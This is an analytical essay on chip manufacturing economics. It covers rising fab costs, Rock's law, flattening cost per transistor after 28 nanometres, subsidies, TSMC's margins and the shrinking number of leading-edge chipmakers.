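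TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, decided against the larger wafers after more than ten internal meetings. According to an interview described by SemiWiki, the company worried that refusing openly would make it look backward, so it announced that it was shifting its priorities to "advanced technology". Most toolmakers and other chipmakers also pulled back. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reported that a joint research programme that included Intel, TSMC and Samsung closed at the end of 2016.

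The larger wafers had rich backers and a target date, so a lack of expectations or vested interests can't explain their failure. The incentives to adopt them differed from those for EUV lithography. A chipmaker without EUV would eventually fall behind one that had it, but companies could keep using 30-centimetre wafers at little risk as long as their competitors did too.

Toolmakers had an extra reason to hesitate. If a machine for the larger wafers processed as many wafers an hour as before, a chipmaker could produce the same area of silicon with 56 per cent fewer machines. Unless toolmakers could charge much more for each machine, they would have paid to develop equipment that reduced their own revenue.

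### Governments and large customers

In the 2020s governments began to spend heavily on fabs, mainly because they wanted chips made on their own territory. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, and in 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing from 25 to 35 per cent. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 is meant to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money. In 2024 Japan announced a plan for at least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support for chips and AI by 2030, and China set up its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). South Korea enlarged its support package in 2025 to 33 trillion won (about $23 billion).

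These figures mix grants, loans and investments, so they can't simply be added up. They also look smaller beside the industry's own spending. TSMC alone expects capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. That one year's spending would be over one and a half times the manufacturing money in the CHIPS Act.

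Subsidies do not necessarily make price-performance improve faster either. A government that pays a company to build in a more expensive place may get a safer supply of chips without getting cheaper ones. TSMC told investors that its overseas fabs still have high production costs and would reduce its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) for several years.

Governments can have a larger effect by keeping a competitor in business. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, which had said the month before that it might stop developing leading-edge processes without a major outside customer. The government paid for the $8.9 billion stake with money it had already awarded to Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for a programme to make secure chips for the military. The deal also lets the government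 buy another 5 per cent of Intel if the company's share of its foundry business falls below 51 per cent, which would make it more costly for Intel to sell that business.

Large customers have also begun to back manufacturers. In July 2025 Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla until 2033. Two months later Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, but didn't commit to having Intel make its chips. But Schaller noted in 1996 that chipmakers were already splitting the cost of new fabs with customers, competitors and even countries.

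Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chip manufacturing project, TeraFab. Zheng reported that TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October 2026 that TSMC was negotiating with TeraFab about several possible forms of cooperation, but that TSMC would have to run any fab itself.

A customer that pays for a fab solves part of the coordination problem, because the manufacturer no longer has to guess whether anyone will buy the chips. But the customer mainly wants to get enough chips. Another fab that uses an existing process adds to installed computing power but does little to develop the next generation. TeraFab will help develop it only if its owners also pay for research, or if their orders make TSMC or a competitor more willing to do so.

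### When scarcity pays

Some companies with money at stake do not want faster growth. If demand is inelastic, chipmakers can earn more by selling less. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.7, a 10 per cent cut in the industry's output raises the price by 16 per cent and revenue by 5 per cent, and also lowers the companies' production costs. With an elasticity of 1.3, the same cut reduces revenue by 2 per cent.

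But a company that cuts output alone gives most of the benefit to its competitors. Suppose it has a quarter of the market and cuts its output by 10 per cent while the others keep theirs unchanged. Even with an elasticity of 0.7, its revenue falls by about 7 per cent and its competitors' revenue rises by nearly 4 per cent. Restraint is much more attractive to a company with most of the market or to a group that acts together.

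The US Department of Justice prosecuted several memory makers for fixing prices between 1999 and 2002, and Samsung agreed to pay a $300 million fine. Memory is scarce again, but the time it takes to build fabs could explain the shortage even if manufacturers aren't deliberately limiting supply.

TSMC has the strongest position at the leading edge and is profiting from scarcity. Zheng reports that its gross margin was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and that its net profit was about half of its revenue. Its capital expenditure in the quarter was $13.8 billion, or 30 per cent of revenue. Wei said demand still far exceeded supply and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts.

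TSMC could have afforded to spend more. But it has nearly 20 fabs under construction and expects much higher capital expenditure from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, which is hard to reconcile with deliberately holding back capacity. It also has good reason to be careful, since it would have idle fabs if its customers' forecasts proved too high. A strong competitor might still have pushed it to build sooner.

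A dominant company can also wait to adopt new technology. ASML delivered the first parts of its newest type of EUV machine, High-NA, to Intel in late 2023, while TSMC expects to begin using High-NA machines in 2030. TSMC may be waiting just because it is cheaper to get more out of the machines it already owns. But a company that feared Intel would gain an early lead would have less freedom to wait.

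### Would lower expectations slow progress?

The effect of lower expectations depends on what people expect less of. If they expect lower demand, nearly everyone has reason to cut back. Foundries postpone new fabs, toolmakers lose orders, and designers plan fewer products.

If they expect slower technical progress instead, some investments become more attractive. Schaller wrote that state-of-the-art fabs became obsolete in three to five years. A $20 billion fab that stays competitive for five years has to earn back $4 billion a year, leaving aside interest and running costs. If slower progress keeps it competitive for eight years, that falls to $2.5 billion a year. Customers might also buy sooner, because they gain less by waiting for a better machine and can expect to keep the one they buy for longer.

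A foundry in this position would build more fabs with its current process and spend less on the next one. Toolmakers would improve their existing machines, materials suppliers would put off new chemicals, and chip designers would try to get more out of transistors already available. Transistor density would grow more slowly, and once designers had used up the easier improvements, price-performance probably would too, but installed computing power could keep growing quickly for years.

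The end of the international roadmap offers a rough test of whether a shared forecast was sustaining the industry's pace. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016) presented the last edition and gave changing research needs as the reason for stopping. HPCwire reported that this edition predicted conventional shrinking would hit an economic barrier in 2021, but insisted that Moore's law would continue in other ways. If the shared forecast had been sustaining the pace, losing the roadmap after such a gloomy final prediction should have slowed the industry.

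The dates don't fit this explanation well. A table in The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* lists when successive foundry processes entered mass production, and its dates match TSMC's. A new process arrived every 2.2 years on average from the end of 2004 to 2015, and every 1.5 years from 2015 to early 2020. The pace then slowed, with TSMC beginning volume production of its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022 and its 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025. These intervals are only a rough guide because the process names don't represent equal amounts of progress, but they show no slowdown when the roadmap ended.

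Intel slowed before the roadmap ended. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2016 that the company had already delayed its 10-nanometre process from 2016 to 2017, and large-scale shipments didn't begin until 2019. TSMC faced the same public forecasts but kept advancing. Intel's delays therefore look more like a problem with its own technology than a collapse of confidence across the industry.

The roadmap had also become less necessary. According to Hexus, 19 companies were making leading-edge transistors in 2001 and only four in 2016. A toolmaker with four possible customers can ask each of them what it plans to buy. The remaining companies also each had a secret roadmap and little reason to compare it with the others, according to Semiconductor Digest.

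Public planning continued in a weaker form. The engineering association IEEE started the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which covers whole computers as well as chips. It lists an update for 2025. Another group produces a roadmap for combining different kinds of chips in one package. But suppliers and designers now depend more on direct agreements and on the dates the large foundries announce.

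This makes expectations easier to coordinate, but it also gives TSMC's expectations much more weight. In the 1990s a chipmaker that lost confidence could expect its competitors to carry on and force it to catch up. If TSMC now delayed its next process, its suppliers would have few other buyers for the new machines, and most designers of leading-edge AI chips would have to wait. Intel and Samsung could take advantage of the delay only if they had enough money and working technology.

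## How the cost of a fab has risen, and what happened to the cost of a transistor

In the early 1970s a fab cost about $4 million, according to Quartz (2026). TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of building and equipping a fab for 2-nanometre chips at $25 billion to $35 billion. The cost has risen about 7,500-fold, yet for most of that time each new process generation made transistors cheaper. The investment loop can continue with expensive fabs as long as transistors keep getting cheaper. It is harder to sustain if they stop, and the best recent estimates suggest that they more or less have.

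### What the money buys

Machines account for 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of a modern fab, according to an analysis that Quartz cites. The share was a little lower for Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, where $11 billion of the $17 billion committed was for machinery. A typical Intel fab contains 1,200 production tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*.

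A fab building is expensive because it has to keep out dust and vibration. The strictest class of clean room allows no more than ten tiny particles in a cubic metre of air, so filters often cover the entire ceiling. Builders leave gaps between the slabs under the lithography machines and the rest of the structure, because a slight vibration can ruin a wafer. Ventilation, exhaust and ultra-pure water systems make up nearly two-thirds of the building's cost, compared with less than a fifth for such services in a family house.

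Lithography machines account for about 20 per cent of the cost of a fab, roughly as much as the whole building. Making the patterns on chips was once much simpler. *Moore's Law: It's Death Has Been Greatly Over-Exaggerated* (Hutcheson, 2003) lists the methods used since 1957, when workers painted patterns by hand with a camel-hair brush and the smallest features were a quarter of a millimetre wide.

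ASML's EUV machines sold for an average of about €240 million each in 2025. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts that year's EUV system sales at €11.6 billion, and ASML's *Financial performance* lists 48 systems sold. Four of them were High-NA machines, which collect light over a wider angle and can print finer detail. These cost more than €350 million (about $400 million) each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (2026). That leaves about €230 million for each of the 44 standard machines. Early standard models cost €100 million to €120 million, and their successors €140 million to €170 million.

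Buyers get more output for the extra money. ASML told investors that its newer standard machines process 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the older ones, and that the price rose to match, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. The older machine cost €170 million, or about €1.06 million for each wafer per hour, and the newer one costs €230 million, or about €1.05 million. A fab that buys the newer model pays much more per machine but needs fewer machines for the same output.

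ASML may not keep pricing this way. Its finance chief said customers had been paying for higher speed but getting better image quality and alignment for free, and that the company was now discussing how to charge for those too. TSMC is reportedly unhappy about this, because putting off High-NA machines saves it less money if standard ones also become more expensive.

The number of manufacturing steps has also grown. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that the planar transistor went untried for a couple of years in the late 1950s because his company couldn't align four mask layers. By the mid-2000s a 90-nanometre chip had seven layers of metal wiring alone. TSMC's 5-nanometre process uses EUV light on up to 14 layers, and each layer needs one machine for every 45,000 wafers a month, according to 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed*. A fab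 that makes 50,000 wafers a month therefore needs about 16 EUV machines, plus older lithography machines for its other layers.

When a machine can't print lines close enough together, chipmakers use multipatterning, which splits the pattern for one layer between several masks and prints them in turn. Every extra exposure requires more coating, etching (removing material) and measurement. If each wafer needs a third more steps, the fab needs roughly a third more machines to make the same number of wafers.

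A chipmaker can save a lot by reusing old machines. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, writes that 60 to 70 per cent of equipment could be reused at the last major transition, but that this share is falling sharply at the newest generations. In the newest transistors, the gate, which switches the current, wraps all the way round the channel that carries it. TSMC's A16 process also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Suppose a new fab would cost $29 billion, three-quarters of it for machines. A company that already owned the building and could reuse 65 per cent of the machines would pay $7.6 billion to convert it, or $15 billion if it could reuse only 30 per cent.

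### Rock's law and its record

Rock's law is named after Arthur Rock, an investor who sat on Intel's board. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, says Moore credited the idea to Rock and dates it to the mid-1960s, which is probably too early because Intel was founded in 1968. Some versions of the law describe the price of manufacturing tools, and others describe the cost of a whole fab.

Moore reported in 1995 that a furnace or a lithography machine cost about $12,000 when Intel set up its first plant in 1968. He expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. That is a thousandfold increase in about 29 years, or a doubling every three years, which is faster than Rock's law. The new machines generally processed no more wafers an hour than the old ones, although each wafer had sixteen times the area.

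Fabs then under construction would cost over $2 billion, and Moore expected work on the first $3 billion fab to begin by 1998. He based his estimates on a plant that processed 5,000 wafers a week. Manufacturers had so far offset rising costs by improving yields and using their machines more, but he saw little room for further gains, and he doubted that revenue could keep up. He had come to think that "the rate of technological progress is going to be controlled from financial realities".

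Costs then stopped rising for a while. *5 Commandments* (Ross, 2003) found that the cost of a fab had levelled off at about $2 billion, while fabs were producing more. Moore had underestimated how much more efficient fabs could become. Larger wafers help to explain the improvement, as chipmakers were moving from wafers 20 centimetres across to the 30-centimetre ones they still use, which have 2.25 times the area.

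Fab costs later began to rise again. *Moore's law: Repeal or renewal?*, an article from about 2013 by the consultancy McKinsey, forecast that state-of-the-art fabs would cost $10 billion or more. None of the costs in the table are adjusted for inflation.

| Date | Cost of a leading-edge fab | Wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | $4 million | not stated | Quartz |
| 1995 | over $2 billion | about 22,000 (20 cm) | Moore |
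| 1998 (forecast) | $3 billion | about 22,000 (20 cm) | Moore |
| 2003 | about $2 billion | not stated | Ross |
| About 2013 (forecast) | $10 billion or more | not stated | McKinsey |
| 2015 | $14 billion | not stated | Quartz |
| About 2020 (5-nanometre) | $16 billion | 50,000 (30 cm) | Bajarin |
| 2026 (2-nanometre and A16) | $28–30 billion | 50,000 (30 cm) | Bajarin |
| 2026 (2-nanometre) | $25–35 billion | not stated | TechSpot |

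The cost of a fab rose from about $2 billion in 2003 to roughly $30 billion in 2026, doubling every six years. If it had doubled every four years, in line with Rock's law, a fab would now cost $108 billion. American consumer prices rose by about 80 per cent over the same period, so the real cost doubled every seven and a half years.

How fast the cost of a fab has risen depends heavily on the starting date. From the early 1970s to 2026 it doubled every 4.3 years on average, which fits Rock's law quite well. But the law is a poor guide to any particular decade, because the cost doubled every 2.7 years up to 1995 and every eight years since. The rise after 1995 was also uneven, with no clear increase until 2003 and then a sevenfold one by 2015.

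Continuing from $14 billion in 2015, Rock's law would predict a cost of about $94 billion for a single fab today. The $165 billion TSMC had committed to Arizona comes to at most $27.5 billion per fab, because it covers six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Quartz, by contrast, writes that the full $165 billion matches what Rock's law would predict for today.

Slower growth in fab costs makes the investment loop easier to sustain. If those costs double every six years instead of every four, the break-even price elasticity of demand falls from 1.5 to 1.33, which is close to Bayoumi and Haacker's estimate for computer hardware.

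### Fab, wafer and transistor

The cost of a fab is hard to interpret without knowing how much the fab makes. "A fab" can mean a single building or several that share a site, and a new one may run well below its eventual capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Node Reportedly Set for 60K Monthly Output in 2026* (2025) describes four TSMC fabs that would together make 60,000 wafers a month, an average of 15,000 each.

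Cost per unit of capacity is a more useful measure. Moore's $2 billion fab of 1995 could process about 6.8 million square centimetres of silicon a month, so each square centimetre of monthly capacity cost about $290. Bajarin's 5-nanometre fab could process 35 million square centimetres a month, at about $450 per square centimetre. The cost per square centimetre therefore rose by a little over half in 25 years, less than general inflation. Fabs became far more expensive mainly because their capacity grew.

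For 2-nanometre and A16 capacity, the figure is about $820. The earliest and latest figures come from different people using different methods, so the long-run change is only approximate. But Bajarin's own estimates show capital cost per wafer of capacity rising by about 80 per cent between the 5-nanometre generation and the newest ones, a bigger rise in about six years than in the previous twenty-five.

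The capital cost of capacity is only part of what a wafer costs to make. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* calculates that processing a wafer costs TSMC less than 10 per cent more in Arizona than in Taiwan, although others had assumed a much larger gap. Labour and construction are more expensive in Arizona, but a lithography machine costs much the same wherever it is installed.

The cost of a transistor, c, depends on all of these things:

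c = (F/N + v) / T

Here F is the cost of the fab, N is the number of wafers it makes before its owner writes off that cost, v is the running cost per wafer (materials, labour, power and repairs) and T is the number of working transistors on a wafer.

Suppose a $10 billion fab makes 50,000 wafers a month for five years, or 3 million wafers in all. The capital cost of the fab is then $3,333 per wafer. If running costs add $4,000 per wafer, each wafer costs $7,333. If each wafer carries 5 trillion working transistors, a billion transistors cost $1.47.

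The next fab costs twice as much, $20 billion, and makes the same number of wafers, so its capital cost is $6,667 per wafer. Running costs rise to $5,000 per wafer because the new process has more steps, which brings the total to $11,667. But the process also doubles the number of transistors per wafer to 10 trillion, so a billion transistors cost $1.17, 20 per cent less than before.

If the new process instead fits only 15 per cent more transistors on a wafer, and everything else is unchanged, a billion transistors cost $2.03, an increase of 38 per cent. Whether an expensive fab pays off depends mostly on how much it increases transistor density.

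For decades, more expensive fabs produced much cheaper transistors. While the cost of a fab rose about 500-fold between the early 1970s and 1995, the price of a transistor in a memory chip fell by a factor of about 1,350, according to Hutcheson's data. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) similarly argued that the cost per transistor had declined even as fabs became more expensive.

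### Did transistors stop getting cheaper after 28 nanometres?

TSMC was mass-producing chips on its 28-nanometre process by 2012. Around that time, several people in the industry predicted that later generations would no longer make transistors cheaper. McKinsey expected cost reductions to flatten below 28 nanometres, mainly because manufacturers would need multipatterning and more expensive lithography. It calculated that moving from 32 to 22 nanometres raised typical fabrication costs by 40 per cent.

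A 40 per cent increase isn't enough by itself to stop transistors getting cheaper. If it applied to each wafer and density doubled, a transistor would still cost 30 per cent less. McKinsey's forecast therefore depended on costs rising faster, or density rising more slowly, in later generations. McKinsey also thought EUV lithography and 45-centimetre wafers could restore the old decline in cost if they arrived by 2015 and 2018 respectively. EUV machines didn't enter volume production until 2019, and the larger wafers never entered it.

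Zvi Or-Bach, chief executive of the chip technology company MonolithIC 3D, claimed in 2014 that the cost of a transistor had already stopped falling at 28 nanometres. His company promotes stacking circuits as an alternative to shrinking them, so he had an interest in making this claim. But Milind Shah of Google, a large buyer of chips, made the same claim at an industry conference in 2023. Semiconductor Digest quotes Shah as saying that each generation used to cut the cost of a transistor to 0.7 of its previous level, but that this stopped at 28 nanometres and the cost has been flat since. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Shah's figures showed a slight increase.

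Intel disagreed with the early forecasts. In the mid-2010s it published charts in which its cost per transistor kept falling at 14 nanometres and was projected to fall again at 10 nanometres. But the charts showed relative values, which outsiders could not easily check, and Intel's 10-nanometre process ran years late. Intel also made its own chips, so its costs could fall while foundry customers paid the same.

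In 2018 the research company IC Insights found that foundries earned slightly more than twice as much per wafer at 20 nanometres and below as at 28 nanometres. EEJournal's *Costs for Sub-20nm Wafers put Another Nail in Moore's Law's Coffin* (2018) argued that this undermined Moore's law, because designers usually use a smaller process to add features instead of getting more chips from each wafer. That explains why a chip might cost more, but the cost of a transistor also depends on how many fit on a wafer. If twice as many fit on a wafer that costs twice as much, each transistor costs the same.

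More recent generations look similar. According to 3DTested, a large processor that costs $233 to make with TSMC's 7-nanometre process costs $238 with its 5-nanometre one. That estimate was made when the 5-nanometre process was new and TSMC had written off little of the equipment, so the process probably became somewhat cheaper later.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the best version of the 3-nanometre process cuts the cost of a transistor by about 15 per cent, the weakest improvement of any major process in over 50 years. This estimate assumes that transistor density rises by 56 per cent. Together, the two figures imply that a wafer costs about a third more. SemiAnalysis expects most designs to gain only about 30 per cent in density. At that higher wafer cost, each of their transistors would cost about 2 per cent more, although designers can adjust their chips to avoid this.

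### The 2-nanometre generation and A16

Estimates of the cost per transistor at 2 nanometres depend largely on the assumed wafer price. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, reports that TSMC claims a density at least 15 per cent higher than in its 3-nanometre process. Widespread rumours in 2025 put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at $30,000, 50 per cent more than the $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer. If so, a transistor would cost about 30 per cent more. Design & Reuse used these prices to argue that the cost per transistor would rise for the first time in a major transition.

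Both prices are doubtful. Jones, who builds cost models for TechInsights, examined TSMC's accounts and concluded that high-volume customers paid thousands of dollars less than $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer. He also expected the 2-nanometre price to be below $30,000. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) later relayed a report that the price had increased by only 10 to 20 per cent. With 15 per cent more density, the cost of a transistor would fall by 4 per cent at the low end of that range and rise by 4 per cent at the high end.

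Bajarin's model puts the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip at about $5.40 with TSMC's 5-nanometre process and about $11 with its later A16 process. The A16 figure could plausibly be anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens, and he is more confident that costs are rising than he is about the exact amount.

Wafer prices are also rumoured to be rising. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* repeats a Taiwanese newspaper report, apparently about A16. At that price, an A16 wafer would cost about 2.6 times as much as a 5-nanometre wafer at $17,000, so transistor density would have to rise by the same factor to keep the cost of a transistor level. Typical density gains of 30 per cent at 3 nanometres and 15 per cent at 2 nanometres multiply to a factor of only 1.5, and A16 is unlikely to make up the rest.

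Wafer prices can rise faster than manufacturing costs when foundries' margins grow. If a foundry's gross margin goes from 50 to 66 per cent and its production costs stay the same, its prices rise by 47 per cent. TSMC's gross margin is now 66 per cent, so it could charge much less and still cover its production costs. By Bajarin's figures, the capital cost of a wafer, spread over five years, rose from about $5,300 at 5 nanometres to $9,700 at the newest generations. That $4,400 increase is only a third of the difference between a $17,000 wafer and a $30,000 one.

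Competition could reverse an increase in margins, but it can do much less about the price of machines or the number of manufacturing steps. Jones thought a $30,000 wafer would push customers towards Intel and Samsung. But even if margins don't rise, density gains of 15 per cent can't offset the increase in capital cost that Bajarin describes.

The cost of a transistor used to fall by about 30 per cent per generation, but it has been roughly flat for several generations. The claim that progress stopped completely at 28 nanometres is too strong, since the best 3-nanometre designs still had cheaper transistors. At A16 the cost will probably rise, perhaps by a lot.

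Buyers of a new process now pay mainly for benefits such as lower power use and higher speed, rather than for cheaper transistors. TSMC's 2-nanometre process uses 30 per cent less power than its 3-nanometre one at the same speed, or runs 15 per cent faster at the same power. The power saving can be worth a lot to a data centre with a large electricity bill, but it is worth less to some other customers. Jones hears that makers of high-performance chips want power wiring on the back of the wafer, but that phone makers don't, because of the cost.

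The price-performance of AI chips kept rising while the cost of a transistor barely changed, so most of the recent gains must have come from better design rather than cheaper transistors.

### The cost of designing a chip

Before a foundry makes the first chip, its customer has to pay for the design, which includes planning the circuits, testing them in simulation and preparing the masks. This cost is the same whether the customer sells a thousand chips or a hundred million. The foundry separately pays to develop its manufacturing process, which McKinsey expected to cost more than $1 billion for each generation below 20 nanometres.

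McKinsey estimated that moving from 32 to 22 nanometres raised design costs by up to 50 per cent. Suppose a chip costs $300 million to design for the current process and $450 million for the next. The extra $150 million adds $1.50 per chip for a company that sells 100 million phone processors, but $1,500 per chip for one that sells 100,000 specialised processors.

If the new process saves $20 per chip in manufacturing, the company needs to sell 7.5 million chips to recover the additional $150 million. If it saves only $5, the company needs to sell 30 million. When the cost of a transistor stops falling, there may be no saving, and customers have to pay the whole design cost through higher prices for faster or more efficient chips.

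In *Design Costs too high?*, Hutcheson warns against assuming that such costs will ruin the industry. People made the same prediction in the 1970s, when the cost of a fab approached $10 million. Many single machines now cost more than that, and chipmakers still line up to buy them. But this demand comes only from the companies that can still afford the machines. GlobalFoundries, once one of the larger foundries, gave up on the leading edge in 2018 because of the cost. Similarly, companies that can't afford a new design can keep using an older process, but they would then not help pay for the next process.

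## Whether fabs can become too expensive to build

If the cost of a fab keeps growing faster than the world economy, eventually nobody will be able to afford one. Rupp and Selberherr (2010), in *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law*, modelled how this could slow the growth of transistors per chip. They thought money might run short before engineers reached the physical limits of the transistor, and that engineers would then reach those limits some years later because of the slower growth.

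### A cap tied to the world economy

In Rupp and Selberherr's model, fab costs rise by a steady percentage each year and gross world product rises by a smaller one. They assume that no fab can cost more than a fixed share, ε, of gross world product. The number of transistors per chip grows at its historical rate as long as fab costs do. Once fab costs reach the cap, they can grow only as fast as the world economy, and transistor counts grow more slowly too.

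Suppose a fab costs F today and gross world product is G. If they grow at continuous rates f and g, the cap starts to bind after t years, where

t = ln(εG/F) / (f − g)

The date of the slowdown depends heavily on ε. If fab costs double every four years and gross world product grows by 5 per cent a year, tripling ε delays the slowdown by about nine years. Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes the results from a 2011 version of the paper, in which the first signs of slower growth appear in 2015 with a cap of 0.01 per cent and around 2025 with a cap of 0.03 per cent.

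Growth would still be exponential after that. At 5 per cent a year, fab costs double in about fourteen years. Under Moore's law and Rock's law together, transistor counts double twice each time fab costs double. At that ratio, transistor counts would double every seven years instead of every two.

### Fab costs as a share of gross world product

The table divides fab costs from the previous section by approximate gross world product in the same year, both in current dollars.

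| Year | Cost of a leading-edge fab | Gross world product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $2 billion | $31 trillion | 0.006% |
| 2003 | $2 billion | $39 trillion | 0.005% |
| 2015 | $14 billion | $75 trillion | 0.019% |
| 2020 | $16 billion | $85 trillion | 0.019% |
| 2026 | $30 billion | $125 trillion | 0.024% |

By 2015 a fab cost almost twice the lower cap. Fabs still cost less than the higher cap, which would be about $37 billion today. If their cost keeps doubling every six years, it will reach the higher cap around 2029.

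These shares depend on what counts as one fab. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) puts the cost of a leading-edge fab at $15 billion to $20 billion, which is at most 0.016 per cent of gross world product. Gwern lists a TSMC fab planned for 2015 at $26 billion, which would have been 0.035 per cent, above both caps.

Fab costs have risen only slowly as a share of gross world product since 2015, growing by about 7 per cent a year while gross world product grew by about 5. This could support the model, since a cap near 0.02 per cent could have held costs back. But a cap would explain the slow rise only if companies wanted more expensive fabs and couldn't pay for them, and TSMC's accounts suggest otherwise.

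TSMC expects its revenue to grow by 44 per cent in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That would bring it to about $176 billion. Its planned capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion is about 0.05 per cent of gross world product. One chipmaker can therefore spend far more in a year than either version of the cap allows for a fab, though this doesn't break the cap, which applies to a single fab.

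TSMC could also afford to spend more. It has NT$2,985 billion (about $93 billion) in cash after subtracting debt, according to 张's report for a Chinese financial news site, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. That would pay for three more fabs. In the third quarter of 2026, it had about $15 billion left over after capital expenditure. It is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five, and analysts on average expect it to spend $75 billion in 2027.

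The cap was therefore assumed, not measured. No company sets its budget as a share of gross world product, and Rupp and Selberherr showed how much the date depends on ε. A fab certainly can't cost more than everything the world produces in a year, but that is a much weaker limit. With fab costs doubling every six years, it would take about 125 years to reach it.

The link between fab costs and transistor counts is doubtful as well. Fabs cost about the same in 2003 as in 1995, yet transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, because chipmakers got more out of each fab.

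### What a fab has to earn

A company deciding whether to build a fab cares about whether sales will repay the cost. Suppose a fab costs F = $30 billion, works at the leading edge for n = 5 years and has to earn investors a return of r = 10 per cent a year. Ignoring taxes and the time it takes to build, the fab must bring in this much each year, after running costs:

F × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) = $7.9 billion

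If the fab makes 50,000 wafers a month and each costs $5,000 to process, running costs add $3 billion a year. The fab then needs annual revenue of $10.9 billion, or about $18,200 per wafer. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), and took in about $10,400 per wafer. That average includes many wafers from older processes, and a new fab can pay for itself only by charging much more.

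Suppose the company can charge $25,000 a wafer. Each sale leaves $20,000 after running costs, and the fab covers its capital cost if it is at least 66 per cent full. But someone also has to pay to develop the process, and that costs the same however many fabs use it. If development costs $5 billion a year, the break-even point looks like this:

| Fabs using the process | Yearly cost of capital and development | Share of capacity the company must sell |
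|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.9 billion | 108% |
| 2 | $20.8 billion | 87% |
| 10 | $84.1 billion | 70% |

A company with one fab loses money even when the fab is full, while a company with ten can leave nearly a third of its capacity idle without losing money. So at the same price and with the same technology, a fab can be too expensive for a small manufacturer and a good investment for a large one.

The accounts of TSMC and Intel show the same advantage of size. TSMC's operating expenses, including research, are 7.8 per cent of its revenue. Intel spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2024, about 31 per cent of its revenue, although some of that went on designing its own chips.

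Fabs have become easier for TSMC to afford. Gwern puts the cost of a fab in 2010 at $5 billion, which was 36 per cent of TSMC's $14 billion revenue that year. A fab cost about 35 per cent of TSMC's annual revenue in 2020 and costs 17 per cent in 2026.

Intel's revenue has not kept up with the cost of fabs. Around 2016, The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* reported a forecast by the consultant Handel Jones that a 5-nanometre fab would cost over $16 billion, nearly a third of Intel's annual revenue. His cost forecast was about right. Intel's revenue was $55.4 billion in 2015 and about $53 billion in 2024, so a $30 billion fab now costs more than half its annual revenue.

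### Fewer companies, each with more customers

The number of leading-edge chipmakers had fallen from 19 to four by 2016, according to Hexus, and GlobalFoundries' exit in 2018 left TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Other counts differ in detail; a Financial Times article that Gwern quotes, for example, found 14 chipmakers at the 90-nanometre generation, nine at 45 nanometres and only two with firm plans for 22.

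A simple calculation comes close to Hexus's figures. According to a 2003 report, also quoted by Gwern, chip industry revenue had grown by about 8 per cent a year since 1994. If that growth had continued while fab costs rose by 19 per cent a year, in line with Rock's law, the number of companies able to afford a fab would have fallen by 9 per cent a year, from 19 in 2001 to between four and five in 2016. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that all 19 companies could only just afford a fab in 2001.

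AMD, Intel's old rival in processors, borrowed to build a fab in Dresden, completed in 2000. Atiq Raza, a former AMD executive, later said the company could have paid for the fab out of profits if it had waited a year, and that its finances never recovered. AMD eventually split off its fabs as GlobalFoundries, whose chief executive estimated in 2017 that a 7-nanometre fab would cost $10 billion to $12 billion and a 5-nanometre one $14 billion to $18 billion. The next year, GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips.

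AMD still designs processors, but TSMC now makes its best ones. When a company stops manufacturing, its orders can move to the remaining manufacturers, which can then spread the cost of the next process over more wafers. Companies that leave can also keep their old fabs running. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* points out that these fabs are cheap to operate once their owners have written off the capital cost.

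Forecasters have underestimated how much chipmakers could spend on fabs and still recover the money. Evertiq's *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009) reported a prediction by Len Jelinek of the research firm iSuppli that below about 20 nanometres, manufacturing tools would cost too much for companies to recoup through volume production. The industry has since brought several such generations into volume production, with fewer companies buying the tools and customers paying much more per wafer. Jelinek was closer to the truth about the cost per transistor, which mostly stopped falling at around that point.

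Concentration can sustain the investment loop only until one company is left. Going from 19 companies to four lets each survivor have almost five times as much revenue from the same total sales. Going from three to one would at most triple the last company's revenue. After that, it could keep up with rising fab costs only if total sales grew.

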